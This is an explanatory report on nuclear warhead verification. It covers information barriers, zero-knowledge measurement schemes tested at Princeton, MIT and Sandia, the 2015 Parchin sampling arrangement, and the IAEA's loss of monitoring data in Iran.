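An information barrier must be both authenticated and certified before anyone can use it. Authentication assures the inspectors that the device's results are accurate, and certification assures the host that the device does not leak secrets. Each side wants to examine the device thoroughly, but each examination is also an opportunity for that side to alter it.

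If the inspectors supply the device, they could hide a chip in it that stores the spectrum or transmits it by radio. The host therefore wants to take the device apart before letting it near a warhead, but the inspectors then have to trust that the host has reassembled it unaltered. If the host supplies the device, it could include a trapdoor that turns every light green when the operator holds a switch down for three seconds. The inspectors would like to take the device home afterwards to check for this, but the host has good reason to keep a machine that has just measured a warhead.

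Seager and colleagues consider protecting the host's secrets the more important of the two concerns and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. This leaves the inspectors with the harder task. A 2020 presentation from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security calls authentication and certification "extremely difficult".

Joint design can make the task easier. Britain and Norway agreed on every part of their barrier together, so neither had to work out what the other's circuits did. They also wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code closer to the processor's instructions, to see which version was easier to check. But a shared design doesn't guarantee that a particular unit matches it, because someone could have altered the unit after the engineers finished it.

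Random selection addresses that problem. In a scheme that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies n identical units. The host takes apart all but two of them, looking for alterations, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues give the chance that an alteration escapes detection as

2 ÷ [n × (n − 1)],

which is about 2 per cent for ten units. That is the chance that the two surviving units are the only two that someone altered. If a single altered unit is enough to leak the secret, the chance that it survives is 2 ÷ n, or 20 per cent for ten units, and the host would need 100 units to reduce it to 2 per cent. Inspectors can use the same method on equipment that the host supplies, by choosing at random which units to take home and which to use. An American team had a related idea between 2005 and 2008, when it built an attribute system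 from ordinary commercial parts and used "blind buying" and random selection to make tampering harder.

Inspectors can also check a device before and after each use without opening it. The TRIS processor sits in a welded steel case, and the welds have a random crystal pattern unique to each case. Inspectors scan the pattern magnetically, which takes about ten minutes, and compare it with earlier scans. The scan can also detect holes that someone has drilled and filled. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the device combines it with the stored programs to calculate a code. The code must match the one from an identical, trusted unit. Because the inspector can choose a new number each time, the host cannot store the right answer in advance.

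These checks cover only what is inside the case and what the software can read. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, Weber, Strother and colleagues report that the first TRIS had its signal analyser outside the protected case, and that one of its chips contained data the software check did not cover. An altered analyser could have sent a false spectrum to an unaltered processor.

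### Old computers and no computers

Modern chips make these devices harder to check because a chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for an X-ray image to show. Nobody can therefore confirm that the chip has no extra circuits. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s instead, because their chips are much simpler. An adversary would also have had to plan the sabotage decades before anyone thought of using those chips to inspect warheads. Both sides would still have to check the software.

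Kowitt and colleagues went further and built an information barrier with no digital processor or software. It has about 500 electrical components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device fires neutrons at the object and counts those that get through in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons arriving in the first window but not in the second, so the ratio of the first count to the second shows whether the object contains it. Inspectors see only the counts, displayed on a row of lights.

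The team tested it at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, with highly enriched uranium as the trusted item and depleted uranium as the fake. The ratios were 0.372 ± 0.008 and 0.482 ± 0.016. They differ by 0.110, with a combined uncertainty of √(0.008² + 0.016²), or about 0.018, so they are about six standard deviations apart, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

This is a strong result for an easy case. The objects were flat sheets at opposite extremes of enrichment, not warheads, and the team has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was unstable on some days, so the main result uses only the two days when it was steady. The detector, its power supply and the cables are outside the 500 components, and someone could tamper with them. The counts could still reveal something about the object, so the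 team disguised them by placing a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam, an idea borrowed from measurements that never record the secret.

### Technology without a treaty

There is currently no treaty under which inspectors could use these devices. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the United States did not try to negotiate a successor before then and has not opened negotiations with Russia or China since.

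On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Work on verification continues at a lower level. A workshop described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) included a tabletop exercise on checking warheads themselves. A UN resolution reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) asks a group of technical experts on disarmament verification to report to the General Assembly's 84th session, which opens in 2029.

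Such groups can compare devices and rehearse inspections, but governments would have to agree on the mass threshold, how large a mismatch to allow and how to choose the first warhead. Each choice affects how much cheating could go undetected and how much information the host reveals.

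## Can a measurement prove a match without recording the secret?

An information barrier records a warhead's secrets and then has to hide them, so both sides have to trust its circuits. Some physicists have tried to design measurements that never record the secrets. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

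Ordinary proofs usually reveal more than the truth of the claim. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, give the example of proving that a number is not prime. The natural way is to write down its factors, but that reveals them. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses random challenges that the person making the claim cannot predict. Cryptographers use such proofs in electronic voting and online auctions, and the proofs could also support claims about AI models.

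### Marbles in two cups

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) explains the method with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number without telling him the number. Suppose each holds 30. She privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob then decides which cup she empties into which bucket, and he counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in each, as Alice had promised, and learns only that the cups matched.

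If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could put 70 marbles in one bucket and 60 in the other and hope that Bob paired them so that each total was 100. Half the time he would pair them the other way and count 90 and 110. He would then know that Alice had cheated and that the cups differed by ten marbles. Her chance of getting away with it five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

### From marbles to neutrons

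Glaser, Barak and Goldston published the best-known version of their warhead proposal in *Nature* in 2014. The cups stand for a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine and an item that the host says is identical. The marbles stand for neutrons that pass through each object, and the buckets stand for the detectors behind it.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with, and the host can add bubbles beforehand by exposing them to neutrons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps:

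1. The two sides agree on a total, which is the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in front of it.
2. The inspectors say which way the containers should face and where they want the detectors.
3. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would add at each position. It secretly preloads each detector with the rest and covers the tubes so that nobody can count them.
4. The inspectors choose which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which goes with the test item.
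5. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides uncover the detectors and count the bubbles.

The preload works like a photographic negative. The host adds more bubbles to the detectors where the warhead blocks more neutrons. If the objects match, the preloaded bubbles and those made by the neutrons add up to the agreed total in every detector.

A host with a fake could prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and another for the fake, but the inspectors would pair them wrongly half the time. With more items, the odds get worse for the host. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider one reference warhead and nine fakes, with a matching preload for each. The reference's own preload has a 1 in 10 chance of ending up with the reference. If the inspectors also miss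 a wrong pairing 10 per cent of the time, the host escapes detection with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Repeating the test reduces this further. As in the marble game, a wrong pairing could also reveal something about the real warhead, so a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets.

### What the counts show

Neutrons arrive at random, so the count varies even for a perfect match. The typical spread is the square root of the expected count. Suppose the agreed total at one position is 5,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead adds 2,000. The host preloads 3,000, and the final count should be 5,000, give or take about 71.

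Suppose that a fake lets through only 1,750 neutrons that make bubbles. The count is then 4,750, which is 250 short of the expected 5,000, or 3.5 times the spread. The shortfall is 5 per cent of the total but 12.5 per cent of what the warhead itself contributes, so the test is less sensitive to changes in the warhead than the 5 per cent figure suggests. A higher total makes the same percentage shortfall easier to detect. With a total of 1,000, a 5 per cent shortfall would be only 1.6 times the spread.

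One odd reading is not enough to reject an item. Glaser and colleagues simulated an array of 367 detectors. With that many, a genuine item would produce at least one reading 3.5 or more standard deviations from the expected total in about 14 per cent of tests, so inspectors need to judge all the counts together.

The simulation replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead and used a total of 1,000. It set the test to wrongly reject 5 per cent of genuine items, which inspectors would then measure again. With only 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the lead fake less than 1 per cent of the time.

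The preload must also carry random noise. If the host put exactly 3,000 bubbles in the detector every time, only the 2,000 from the measurement would vary, and the spread would be 45 instead of 71. The square of that spread is the secret number, 2,000, and inspectors who saw 200 repeat readings could estimate it to within about 10 per cent. When the host preloads the detector with neutrons, the preload varies by about 55. The combined spread is then √(55² + 45²), or about 71, whatever the warhead's share of the total. The inspectors could have predicted both the average and the spread before the test began.

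### Metal cubes at Princeton

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and put seven bubble detectors behind them. For each pattern, they added up ten exposures to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The table gives the chance that a genuine item would differ from the agreed total by at least as much as each pattern did.

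| Pattern under the hood | Chance of a genuine item differing this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious, but the last would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results that a genuine item would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent limit would have caught it, but would also wrongly reject one genuine item in 20. More bubbles or repeated tests could better distinguish fakes from genuine items.

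The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Fast neutrons also distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable kind undetected. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposes adding a measurement with slower neutrons, and simulates it on a plutonium sphere whose share of plutonium-239 was lowered from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent.

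### A secret foil at MIT

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using nuclear resonance fluorescence, which identifies isotopes directly. A nucleus absorbs a gamma ray of a particular energy and then emits one, and each isotope has its own set of these energies.

A gamma-ray beam containing many energies passes through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs some of the gamma rays at specific energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining gamma rays and emits new ones, which the detectors count. Shielding blocks radiation coming directly from the warhead to the detectors.

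The count depends on both the warhead and the foil. Suppose the detectors record 60 units. The foil might give 100 units on its own, with the warhead letting 60 per cent through, or 80 units, with the warhead letting 75 per cent through. The inspectors cannot tell which, but if they use the same foil for both objects, identical warheads should give the same reading. The two sides can keep the foil under joint custody between measurements so that nobody swaps it.

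The MIT team tested this with depleted uranium plates between sheets of plastic, which stood in for explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* gives the differences from the reference in standard deviations:

| Test item | Difference from the reference |
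|---|---|
| Genuine item, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced by lead (two measurements) | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thicker item, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
| Thicker item, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

An alarm set at 3 would have caught every fake without flagging the genuine item. The team suggests setting it at 5 if avoiding false alarms matters more, but that would have missed the fake with half its uranium. By chance alone, a genuine item would exceed 3 in about one test in 370. The real rate could be higher because the beam varied from day to day, which was the main cause of the 1.7.

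Each object took about an hour to measure, but these were thin plates. Real warheads would absorb much more of the beam, and the isotopes that matter most in them give weaker signals. The team estimates that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium weapon in 15 to 20 minutes per orientation, while the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours. The team had not yet tested a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. To catch one, inspectors would measure the warhead from several random directions.

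### How the secret could still get out

The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the disguised measurements and not just a yes or no. An isotope produces several peaks at different energies, and inspectors might combine them to work out the thickness of both the foil and the warhead. The team addresses this by placing extra plates of warhead material in the beam, in amounts the host also keeps secret. Inspectors could then calculate at most the combined amount of material in the plates and the warhead.

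Engel and Danagoulian (2019) apply the same idea to a neutron beam in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They conclude that a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would hide any useful information. If inspectors deduced that the beam had passed through 6 kilograms of plutonium in total, they would know only that the warhead contained no more than that.

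Measuring from many directions creates another risk, because the readings could together reveal the object's structure. In the MIT design, one detector adds up everything that reaches it, so a single reading contains no picture. But Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, reconstructed the layers inside simple spheres from 1,030 such readings, which were simulated with 1 per cent noise. This was easier than attacking a real inspection, since they left out the foil and assumed that the object was symmetrical with a known centre. The result still gives the host a reason to limit the number of readings. The host could also use a different foil for each direction, as the MIT team had suggested.

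The Princeton method can leak information through small errors. If the neutron dose is 1 per cent too low, a detector expecting 2,000 bubbles from the warhead will be 20 short, and one expecting 4,000 will be 40 short. In a single test, the random spread of 71 hides both shortfalls. Averaging 100 tests cuts the spread to about 7, and the pattern of shortfalls becomes a faint image of the warhead. If the beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload, which reveals the whole image.

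Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia examined these problems in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They pointed out that if the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges will show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. One remedy, which Glaser and colleagues had also suggested, is to mix up the tubes before anyone counts them. The inspectors could still see that some counts were wrong, but not where in the warhead the difference lay. The Sandia group was unsure whether the size of the variations could still reveal something.

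Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host check the detectors before the inspectors read them. The inspectors would photograph the detectors without developing the film, and the host would then look for leaks in private. If it found none, the inspectors could count the bubbles and compare them with the photographs to confirm that nobody had changed the detectors. This protects an honest host from an accidental leak, but a dishonest host could cancel every test in which the inspectors' choice exposed its fakes. The two sides would need to limit cancellations or count them as failures.

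Inspectors will also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trust it. If the detectors hold a warhead's preload, this test would reveal part of the secret. The two sides could instead use harmless objects and a preload made for those objects, but that would not show how well the equipment detects a fake warhead.

### Does the reference have to be there every time?

None of these methods can show whether the reference warhead is real, and templates have the same weakness. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, note that every item could match and still be equivalent to an empty container. The Princeton protocol also requires the reference to be available at each inspection, so inspectors need continuity of knowledge of a whole warhead for as long as the inspections last, whereas a template system only has to protect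 a stored measurement.

Sandia has developed an alternative that loads no secret into the equipment. Marleau (2025), in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, objects that the Princeton preload and the MIT foil must both stay hidden, which makes it harder for inspectors to check the equipment. Sandia's device places two items on opposite sides of one detector, with a rotating mask around it. Wherever the mask is open on one side, it is closed in the same place on the other. As the mask turns, more radiation reaches the detector from one item and less from the other. If the items are identical, the total stays constant.

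The inspectors can open and examine the device before the test. During the test, they see only whether the count has crossed an agreed upper or lower limit. Researchers tried an early version on pieces of plutonium oxide at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and it could tell matching arrangements from different ones. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) later demonstrated a neutron version that correctly accepted matches and rejected mismatches, in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*.

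This device can also leak information. The count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask pass the detector, and Marleau warns that saved data from many repeated measurements could reveal design information. The device also relies on radiation that the items emit themselves, so a fake with a radiation source of the right shape and strength might pass. An advantage is that inspectors could compare items in pairs and link them to a trusted warhead later. If A matches B and B matches the trusted warhead, A should be genuine, though small permitted differences could add up along a long chain of comparisons.

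No treaty has used any of these methods, and the Princeton and MIT experiments described here used stand-ins for warheads. The MIT team says that weapons laboratories would have to assess the technique with real weapon isotopes and classified shapes, which universities cannot do. Some of that work may be under way, since Sandia's project included a measurement campaign at the Pantex dismantlement plant. A recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy builds on the MIT approach, according to Kowitt and colleagues, whose circuit without digital parts also relies on a secret foil.

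## Did the Parchin arrangement protect secrets at the cost of verification?

Iran makes conventional explosives at Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometres south-east of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had also used one building there for nuclear weapons research. In September 2015, after years of refusals, Iran gave the IAEA samples from that building, on condition that Iranians collected them. The IAEA probably lost some evidence because its inspectors could not collect the samples themselves, but it probably lost more because of the years of construction work beforehand.

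### The wrong buildings

Iran first let inspectors into Parchin in January 2005, after a member State told the IAEA about explosives tests there. The IAEA had picked out four areas of interest, but Iran opened only five buildings in one of them, according to UN News' *Iran denies UN nuclear watchdog a second visit to military complex* (2005). The inspectors could move freely in and around those buildings and take samples. When they asked to see another area, Iran replied that it had already met their expectations.

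Iran relented in November 2005. Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005) reports that Olli Heinonen, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, went to Parchin with two inspectors, who took swipe samples themselves. The IAEA found no nuclear material in the samples.

Neither visit included the building that later came under suspicion. In November 2011, the IAEA (2011) reported information from member States that Iran had installed a large explosives chamber at Parchin in 2000. The chamber was designed to contain a blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosives. That would suit hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosives squeeze a stand-in for a bomb's core so hard that the metal flows like a liquid. The IAEA considers such experiments a strong sign of possible weapons work. Its staff had used satellite images to choose where to go in 2005 and had not known about this building.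 Iran later argued that the IAEA had already inspected Parchin, but the complex covers about 40 square kilometres and has hundreds of buildings.

### Refusals and building work

The IAEA identified the building in March 2011. In January 2012 it told Iran the location and began asking for access. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, so the IAEA could not use complementary access. A 2010 Security Council resolution required Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to every site it requested, but Iran still refused.

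Satellite images showed almost no activity near the building between February 2005 and January 2012. After the first request for access, they showed lorries, large amounts of liquid running out of the building, covers over its exterior and earth being removed across more than 25 hectares (IAEA, 2012). The IAEA warned in November 2012 that these changes would seriously undermine its ability to verify anything there. The Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a troubling precedent for inspections in Iran* describes work still going on in August 2015, a few weeks before the sampling.

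Iran said it was repairing a road damaged by floods. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, an essay published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also gives reasons to doubt that Iran was hiding evidence. The workers had left the ground west of the building almost untouched, which would be odd if they were burying contamination, and the suspicious covers looked like roof insulation. The essay also casts doubt on whether the chamber existed, since a country developing its first bomb could test explosives more easily outdoors or in a tunnel.

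These doubts about Iran's motives are reasonable, but replacing walls and roofing removes surfaces that inspectors would want to wipe for samples, whatever the reason for the work.

### How the sampling worked

On 14 July 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. That day, Iran and the IAEA also signed a "road-map" for settling old questions about weapons research by the end of the year. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin. The Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* reproduces a draft that two unnamed officials said matched the final version.

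Amano, the IAEA's Director General, and Varjoranta, its head of safeguards, described the process to reporters on 21 September. Varjoranta (2015), in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, listed 12 required elements and said that Iran had taken part in one. Together with the draft, his list gives this sequence:

1. The IAEA sets written procedures, tests the equipment, trains everyone involved and has independent reviewers check the plan. It also looks for weaknesses in the plan and cannot go ahead until it has eliminated them.
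2. The two sides agree on sampling points that meet the IAEA's requirements. The draft provided for seven samples from inside the building and others from two points outside the complex.
3. Iranian staff wipe the surfaces under continuous surveillance. At Parchin, this involved video and still cameras and GPS tracking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015).
4. The samples go into IAEA containers under IAEA seals. If the record of who has held them is broken at any point, the process must start again.
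5. The IAEA takes the samples to Vienna, analyses them and reports the results.

Neither official explained how the IAEA would divide the samples. Its usual practice, which the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf describes for the Arms Control Association, is to fill several bags with swipes at each location. Staff replace the labels with numbers, analyse one set themselves and send others to laboratories chosen at random from a network of 18 in nine countries. The laboratories do not know where the samples came from, and their results must agree.

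Hibbs and Shea (2015), in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*, expected Iran to receive its own set of samples and both sides to seal another set in reserve. Iran could then check that nobody had planted evidence, and the two sides could settle a disagreement by testing the reserve set.

It is unclear who supplied the cameras. Varjoranta spoke of "our" camera systems, but the draft refers to "Iran's authenticated equipment". If the cameras were Iranian, the IAEA had to be sure that the pictures showed what was really happening, which is the same problem an inspector faces when using a host's device to measure a warhead.

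### Can the host do the wiping?

Iran's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said Iranian experts had taken the samples "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", according to The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*. In *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken the swipe samples but said they did so under the IAEA's "responsibility and monitoring". He vouched for the samples' authenticity but did not say that inspectors had been in the room. Both accounts would be true if the IAEA had watched remotely.

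If Kamalvandi was right, the experts who defended the method had assumed closer supervision than Iran allowed the IAEA. Hibbs and Shea wrote before the sampling that inspectors would probably choose the exact spots and watch closely as Iranians wiped them. Rauf thought sampling by the host state would be unusual but technically sound if inspectors supplied the kits and were physically present with a direct view. Two Western diplomats had also told Reuters that inspectors would be there.

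The precedents are also weaker than they first appear. Varjoranta said the IAEA had cooperated with more than 40 States in a similar way. Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Iran, said he knew of no other case in which a country suspected of weapons work had collected its own samples. Both men could be right, because Varjoranta did not say that any of those States had been suspected of weapons work. Supporters of the arrangement also cited South Africa, which filmed the destruction of its nuclear test shafts for the IAEA in 1993. But the Wisconsin Project points out that IAEA staff visited the shafts before and after the destruction.

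A host could cheat while taking samples by swapping the cloths, wiping a different surface or barely touching the right one. Seals protect the cloths once they are in the container. GPS can help confirm that the staff are at the right building, but it is not precise enough to identify a patch of wall, so cameras have to show which surface is wiped. Working cameras with a clear view would make all three methods difficult.

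Cameras are less useful for deciding where to wipe for samples. Heinonen said in HR Voices' *Parchin Inspection Plan Won't Work, IAEA's Credibility On the Line, Says Ex-Deputy* that someone in the room can look from several angles and notice where a host has painted or scraped a surface badly. Those are the best places to sample. An inspector could point them out and let an Iranian do the wiping, so keeping inspectors out of the room weakened verification more than having Iranians take the samples.

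Iran had some legitimate reasons for wanting control of the sampling. Inspectors can carry uranium particles on their clothes from an earlier inspection, and a false positive at Parchin would have been very damaging. Iran also feared spying on its conventional weapons. But keeping inspectors out during the sampling could have protected few secrets inside the building, since Amano and Varjoranta walked through it on 20 September. A diplomat told Reuters that the arrangement was a compromise to let Iran save face, and that explanation fits the visit better than a need to hide the building's interior.

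### What the IAEA found

The two men saw no explosives chamber and no equipment. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2 December 2015) records signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that seemed incomplete.

Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated such long-term storage. The IAEA also obtained new satellite images that supported earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. It concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building.

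A footnote reports two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA judged that two particles were too few to show a connection with the use of nuclear material. American officials later said the particles probably came from past weapons work, according to FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016). More samples might have helped settle the question, but the road-map left less than three months between the sampling and the deadline for the final report.

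The results are modest evidence that Iran did not tamper with the swipes. Iran could have added traces of explosives to support its story, and it had a strong reason to keep uranium out. The results do not show that the agreed spots were the best ones to sample, or that the original surfaces were still there.

The IAEA based its wider conclusion on much more than Parchin. It judged that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some of this work continued after that, but the IAEA had no credible indications of any after 2009.

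### Had the evidence already gone?

More than 1,300 days passed between the IAEA's first request for access and the day Iranian staff took swipe samples from the walls. According to the final assessment, the work at the site during that time had "seriously undermined" verification. Even if inspectors had taken the samples themselves, they could not have tested any wall that builders had already removed.

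Uranium is hard to remove completely. In 2008, inspectors found processed uranium particles at a bombed site in Syria after the government had demolished the building and bulldozed the ground. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA laboratory that analyses such samples, said cleaning could not remove nuclear traces, according to NTV's *It's impossible to hide nuclear work*.

But the suspected experiments at Parchin might have left no uranium to find. The IAEA had information that Iran made imitation bomb components from dense metals such as tungsten, and a sealed chamber could have kept any uranium from spreading through the building. If Iran had used tungsten in such a chamber and then removed it, the swipe results could have been the same as if no experiment had taken place. Earlier access might have let inspectors see the chamber, if it was still there in 2012. The IAEA could establish only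 that it was gone by September 2015.

### A limit of 24 days

The 2015 deal included a timetable for settling disputes over access to undeclared places. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, which restored the 24-hour notice for complementary access but set no deadline for resolving a refusal. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* sets out the new steps:

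| Days after the IAEA requests access | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern |
| 15–21 | If they fail, a Joint Commission decides what Iran should do, with at least five of eight votes |
| 22–24 | Iran carries out the decision |

The commission's members were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The five Western members could outvote the other three, but only if all five agreed.

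INSS, an Israeli research institute, notes that only the IAEA could start the process. The agency first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran to clarify them, and this stage had no time limit. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* argues that Iran could use this stage to stall, for example by questioning the IAEA's sources. If Iran ignored the commission's decision, the other governments could begin a further dispute procedure, which would take more time.

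The Washington Times (2015) reported that the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, was confident that environmental samples would still reveal nuclear activity after 24 days. According to Wyoming Public Media (2015), Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared the delay to warning a drug dealer about a search of his laboratory.

In a New York Times article reposted by Townhall, Heinonen agreed that Iran could not erase a large facility in three weeks without leaving traces, but he worried about smaller work, such as making uranium components for a weapon. In Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015), David Albright, a former inspector in Iraq, added the examples of high-explosives experiments and a small plant for making centrifuges. A copy of the Times article on News Sniffer shows that even Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator who thought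 inspections without notice were unachievable, wanted a shorter limit.

The critics had a stronger case than Moniz on explosives tests with substitute metals, the kind of work the IAEA suspected at Parchin, though his was stronger on enrichment and other work that spreads uranium or plutonium. A host may need time to cover conventional weapons, but it is hard to see why that should take 24 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host to admit challenge inspectors to an undeclared military site within five days of learning its location.

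Still, 24 days would have been a great improvement on what happened at Parchin. The IAEA reported the demolition and earth-moving over several months, so inspectors arriving in February 2012 would probably have found the building much closer to its original state. But the limit could work only while enough members of the commission would vote to enforce it. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members were one vote short.

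## What happened when Iran sealed the data, removed cameras and then stopped inspections?

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA watched parts of Iran's programme that ordinary safeguards do not cover, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began dropping its commitments in May 2019. In February 2021, Iran ended the extra monitoring. Over the next five years, the IAEA lost the use of its recordings, then the cameras, then some of its best inspectors, and finally access to almost every nuclear facility in the country.

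### Recordings under two seals

In a letter of 15 February 2021, reproduced by the IAEA (2021), Iran listed eight "voluntary transparency measures" that it would stop on 23 February, including the Additional Protocol and the monitoring of centrifuge manufacture. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, flew to Tehran and agreed a stopgap two days before the deadline. In a joint statement published by the IAEA, Iran promised to keep applying its comprehensive safeguards agreement in full, so inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. The IAEA would also continue some of the extra monitoring for up to three months.

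Cameras, an online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant kept running, but the data stayed in Iran, where inspectors could not look at them, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The storage media carried both an IAEA seal and an Iranian one, according to the IAEA (2021), so neither side could open them without the other finding out. Iran's envoy said the IAEA would receive all the data if the United States lifted its sanctions and Iran returned to the deal, and that Iran would otherwise delete them, according to Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*. The three months ended without a return to the deal, but the two sides kept the arrangement going until June 2022.

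The arrangement was a form of escrow. If the deal was revived, inspectors could compare the recordings with Iran's declarations and check, for example, whether a workshop had made as many centrifuge rotors as Iran reported. The IAEA hoped this would restore its continuity of knowledge. The seals made it hard for Iran to alter the recordings.

But if Iran had diverted centrifuge parts in March 2021, the IAEA would have learned of it only when it received the sealed recordings, if it ever did. When inspectors leave sealed papers at a chemical plant, they can open them on their next visit, but the release of Iran's data depended on American sanctions, which neither the inspectors nor Iran's plant operators controlled.

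### The missing memory at Karaj

On 23 June 2021, an apparent act of sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel, removed the IAEA's four cameras and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September. One camera was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two seemed intact, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). One camera's storage unit was missing.

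The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Grossi doubted the camera's memory unit had simply vanished. An Iranian official replied that the attack had destroyed it, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. A wrecked camera with no memory unit is consistent with both explanations. The seals could show whether someone had tampered with a recording, but they could not replace one that no longer existed.

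The IAEA wanted new cameras in place before the workshop restarted, but Iran did not allow this until December, so the agency could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. Suppose it could make parts for 100 centrifuges a month (an invented figure) and ran for six months without cameras. Iran might then have had unrecorded parts for 600 centrifuges. In 2022, it was running cascades of 166 advanced centrifuges at Fordow, so 600 would fill three of these with about 100 to spare. A gap of a few months can do lasting damage because inspectors could later count every centrifuge Iran showed them and still not know whether there were others.

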